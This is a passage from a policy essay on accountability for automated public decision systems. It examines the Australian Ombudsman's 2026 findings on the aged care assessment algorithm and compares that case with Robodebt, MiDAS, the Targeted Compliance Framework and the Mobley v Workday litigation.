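The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, investigates complaints about federal agencies. When he opened his inquiry in April 2026, HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted that he was examining complaints about the assessment system, not the algorithm itself. His 104-page report, published on 26 October 2026, makes ten recommendations. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often people received the wrong result.

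The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he concluded that the public could not tell how an assessor's answers produced a result. He called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. The official also noted that the published rules described two of the algorithm's three layers but left out the equations for the third, which adjusts for complications in a person's circumstances. Both statements can be true, since the department's own staff could examine the algorithm in full and outsiders could not.

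In its response to the Ombudsman, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had helped it revise the algorithm. He replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Assessors had tried out the questions, but nobody had tested the final rules on real funding decisions. This may explain why Aged Care Guide reports evidence to the Senate that the department never trialled the algorithm before the launch, although it had held a trial.

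The ombudsman also found problems with how the department oversaw the people who collect the information. *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* (UA.News) reports that the department did not enforce the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations or check that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications. Some bad results may therefore come from bad answers, as the department had suggested, but the department was responsible for making those checks. *Aide à domicile* (Social Mag, 2026) reports that he also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to find faults.

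Bovens's scheme fits these findings closely. Assessors could not explain results whose workings they had never seen, and the department was poorly placed to explain them either. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, the Ombudsman found that the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal rules and perhaps still did not understand them. The consequences often fell on people like the woman in one complaint he describes, who had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

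He mainly recommended changing the law so that the officials who approve assessments could replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which did not commit it to act. Ombudsmen can investigate and publish, but they generally can't compel an agency to act. As a forum, the Ombudsman therefore satisfies the first two parts of Bovens's definition well but the third only weakly.

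### The Senate's recommendation and the government's reasons

A month later a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law. Its interim report on the home care programme makes 19 recommendations, including one to let clinicians override the algorithms, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The committee had been due to finish that month but extended its inquiry to November 2027. The committee's senators from Labor, the governing party, reserved their comments until the final report.

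The opposition has introduced a bill to restore the override. The bill would also require each notice to explain how the tool produced the result, and let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment, according to HelloCare (2026). *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a petition, says that the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house.

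The government's main argument is that money for aged care is limited and a standard formula gives similar help to people with similar needs. Meehl's followers would recognise this argument, and the field evidence on overrides gives it some support. If assessors could raise anyone's level, people with the most sympathetic assessors might get more than their share. Overrides could also become routine, as they did among the car parts managers.

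The argument also holds only if the formula is reasonably accurate, and the Australian department has not published comparisons with professionals like those Meehl's followers relied on. Critics also doubt that money explains the low results, since the government underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, according to figures the MP Rebekha Sharkie gave Parliament. Rae attributes the underspend to providers that could not expand fast enough.

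The government has promised an independent review of how the algorithms set funding and priority, due to report in the first half of 2027. On 16 October 2026 it also announced a new way to have results reviewed in exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. A process announced in July already let assessors refer questionable results to the department, but the Ombudsman doubted it was enough.

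Assessors would still be unable to correct a result at the time of the assessment. That may be acceptable, since a central team could apply the same standard across the country. But the team's usefulness will depend on how quickly it decides and how narrowly it defines "exceptional". A woman whose condition worsens every month may gain little from a correct decision six months later.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework, Robodebt and MiDAS

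Three other automated systems kept running after people knew they were faulty, and each took money from poor people.

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, suspends and eventually cancels the benefits of unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. In April 2022 the law changed so that, for some cancellations, an official had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding whether to cancel. Nobody built that step into the computer system, which went on cancelling payments as before. The Ombudsman later found that 964 people had lost their payments in this way by July 2024.

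The system's treatment of suspensions, a lesser penalty, is also under dispute. ACOSS (2025), a council of welfare organisations, says it has warned ministers about the harm since 2018 and that suspensions affect nearly 240,000 people every three months. When the Ombudsman published a second report on the cancellations, the head of the employment department accepted the recommendations that applied to the department. But the department's apology, *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (DEWR, 2025), adds that responsibility for some recommendations from both reports is shared with Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, so the problem of many hands continued.

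Robodebt had a different fault. From 2015, the government compared the income people had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits with a fortnightly average of their annual income in tax records. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. The system spread her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she seemed to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, though she had truthfully reported earning nothing. People in her position then had to prove that they owed the government nothing, often with payslips from years before.

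Lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014, before the scheme started, that this use of averages did not fit the law. Officials went ahead, and the proposal that reached cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. The government did not stop relying on averages until November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee lists the deliberate withholding of information among the scheme's failings in *Accountability and justice* (2022). One person told the senators that staff had insisted on the telephone that the person's circumstances had changed when they had not. "How do you fight that?" the person asked, in testimony reproduced in *Robodebt* (2022).

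In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that searched claims for discrepancies and could find a person guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the file. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which people had not worked. It sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that claimants no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as an admission. People had to repay the benefits with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings made entirely by the system and concluded that 93% were wrong.

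| System | What was known, and by whom | When it was known | When the practice stopped | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Compliance Framework | Employment department officials knew that cancellations skipped a step the law required | 2023 | July 2024 | 964 people who lost their benefits |
| Robodebt | Social services lawyers thought the use of averages was unlawful | 2014 | November 2019 | More than 400,000 people, and later taxpayers |
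| MiDAS | Claimants and a trade union told a federal court that the system accused innocent people | April 2015 | August 2015 | About 40,000 people accused of fraud, and later taxpayers |

The delay was longest where the people who knew about the problem had the least reason to speak up. Robodebt promised large savings, and a lawyer probably had little to gain by repeating unwelcome advice. In Michigan, people outside the agency took their complaint to court, and the agency ended fully automatic findings within months, though many people waited years for compensation.

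The people who chose the system paid little of the cost in any of the three cases. A judge approved a Robodebt settlement worth about A$1.8 billion in 2021, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, all of it public money. A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023. An official inquiry then found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had already left. Michigan settled a class action for US$20 million in 2022.

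Robodebt and the benefit cancellations were unlawful, so a court could in principle stop them. The Integrated Assessment Tool is different because the Australian aged care rules themselves require assessors to follow the algorithm. An applicant who says that her result is clinically absurd may therefore have no legal error to point to, and her best hope is a change to the rules.

### The moral crumple zone

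The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system and its makers. When the system fails, the blame falls on the person nearest to it, who had little control over what happened.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts focused on the operators' error. The operators did make mistakes, but the designers had given them a misleading instrument and little training for such an event.

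Australian assessors are in much the same position. They control the answers that go into the algorithm, so blaming them for a bad result is plausible and sometimes fair. But they can't see how much each answer counts or change the result. An assessor who thinks level 3 is wrong for her client has an incentive to change her answers and record him as slightly worse than he is. This would protect him, but it would also corrupt the data the department uses to revise the algorithm, and leave her personally at fault if anyone found out.

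Elish warns about who will probably get the blame, which doesn't settle who deserves it. An assessor who never looked at a client's medical records would deserve some of it, however bad the tool was. A useful test is whether the assessor could have prevented the harm with the information and authority available.

### *Mobley v Workday*

A supplier may try to shift responsibility the same way. Workday sells software that thousands of employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time, once within an hour in the middle of the night. He sued Workday in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

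Workday argues that it only supplies software and that its customers make the hiring decisions. SCHUFA made a similar argument about banks, and UnitedHealth makes one when it calls nH Predict a guide. Workday's argument has some merit, because employers choose the requirements for a job, decide which features to switch on and can interview anyone they like. They also have much more power than an Australian assessor, so it is harder to see them as a crumple zone.

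An employer that receives a ranked list may have no idea why a candidate came last. If Mobley sued each employer separately, each could say that it had relied on a reputable product, and he would have to find out how the product worked in every case. Only Workday can see what happens across all of its customers, so it is much better placed to notice that older applicants do badly everywhere.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to continue. She reasoned that employers may have made Workday their agent by handing over part of managers' traditional work, rejecting some candidates and moving others forward. A company that sold a spreadsheet would not become an agent merely because an employer used it to sort applicants. She rejected the separate claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and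 over who choose to join, and in July she extended the group to people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought.

These preliminary rulings did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. The court could still break up the group after both sides exchange evidence. But if the agency theory survives, the fact that an employer made the final decision will not by itself protect the supplier from liability, and the employer can remain liable too. That would give both a reason to find out what the software does.

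### Remedies and the evidence for them

Organisations could start by stating what a model is for and where it has not been tested. Mrs Lane's agency might write that its score predicts emergency visits within six months, that nobody has checked it on people whose carers are leaving, and that staff must not use it to end care that someone already receives. Such a statement takes little effort to write, and it lets an appeal panel ask better questions.

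There is little good evidence that stating limits works by itself. Taylor Fry stated the limits of its review clearly, but in a document for its client that the public saw only years later. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* required a written warning about COMPAS, but judges still had no way of telling how far to discount a score. A limit is more likely to matter if an organisation has to meet a condition before going beyond it. For example, the Australian department could have promised to keep the override until an independent study showed that the algorithm did as well without it. Green's proposal for public approval before a launch would be one way to extract such promises.

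There is better evidence for monitoring appeals and overrides, but most of it comes from cases where organisations ignored what they learned. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several Robodebt cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so it avoided a higher court ruling that would have applied to everyone. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and other people in the same position never heard of them. Each successful appeal corrected one debt without changing the scheme.

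Appeals also give a distorted picture, because most people do not appeal. An agency could correct for this by reassessing a random sample. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions a year and arranges 200 extra visits in which independent clinicians reassess cases without seeing the algorithm's result. If the clinicians reach a substantially different level in 20 cases, the estimated disagreement rate is 10%, with a margin of error from about 7% to 15%. That would mean roughly 700 to 1,500 doubtful decisions a year, most of which would probably never reach a reviewer. Clinicians can be wrong too, so the agency would need to examine the 20 cases before changing anything.

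Someone also has to act on the results. Many organisations could name an owner for each model, who could suspend it and would have to publish the reasons for keeping it running after a serious warning. This would give a forum, in Bovens's terms, someone to question. The idea is attractive because of the problem of many hands. In Australia, the minister makes the rules, the department designs the algorithm, separate organisations employ the assessors and another official signs the decision.

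The evidence for this remedy is a few cases rather than a comparison of organisations with and without an owner. The employment department paused its unlawful cancellations in July 2024 without a court order, which shows that senior officials can stop part of a system. But it had known of the problem since the year before, so having the power to stop did not make anyone use it quickly. An organisation might also name a junior manager who can't in practice switch anything off, creating another crumple zone. The owner should be senior enough to lose something if the model goes wrong.

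An independent audit can reveal errors that nobody inside wanted to find, but only those the auditor is instructed to look for. Taylor Fry's independent review examined the data but not the algorithm, and the Ombudsman's examined the administration but not the clinical results. The national audit office has listed the assessment system as a possible audit, according to ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*. An applicant who read about this scrutiny could reasonably assume that somebody had checked whether the algorithm gives people enough help, but neither review did.

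The review due in 2027 could do that. The department published more information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, though the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. Reproducing them would show only that the software follows its rules, which matters after cases like Allegheny County's faulty scores. To judge whether the rules are good, the reviewers would need to compare the algorithm's levels with those clinicians choose independently, and to find out what happened to people afterwards, including how many at each level went into hospital or a nursing home because the help at home ran out.
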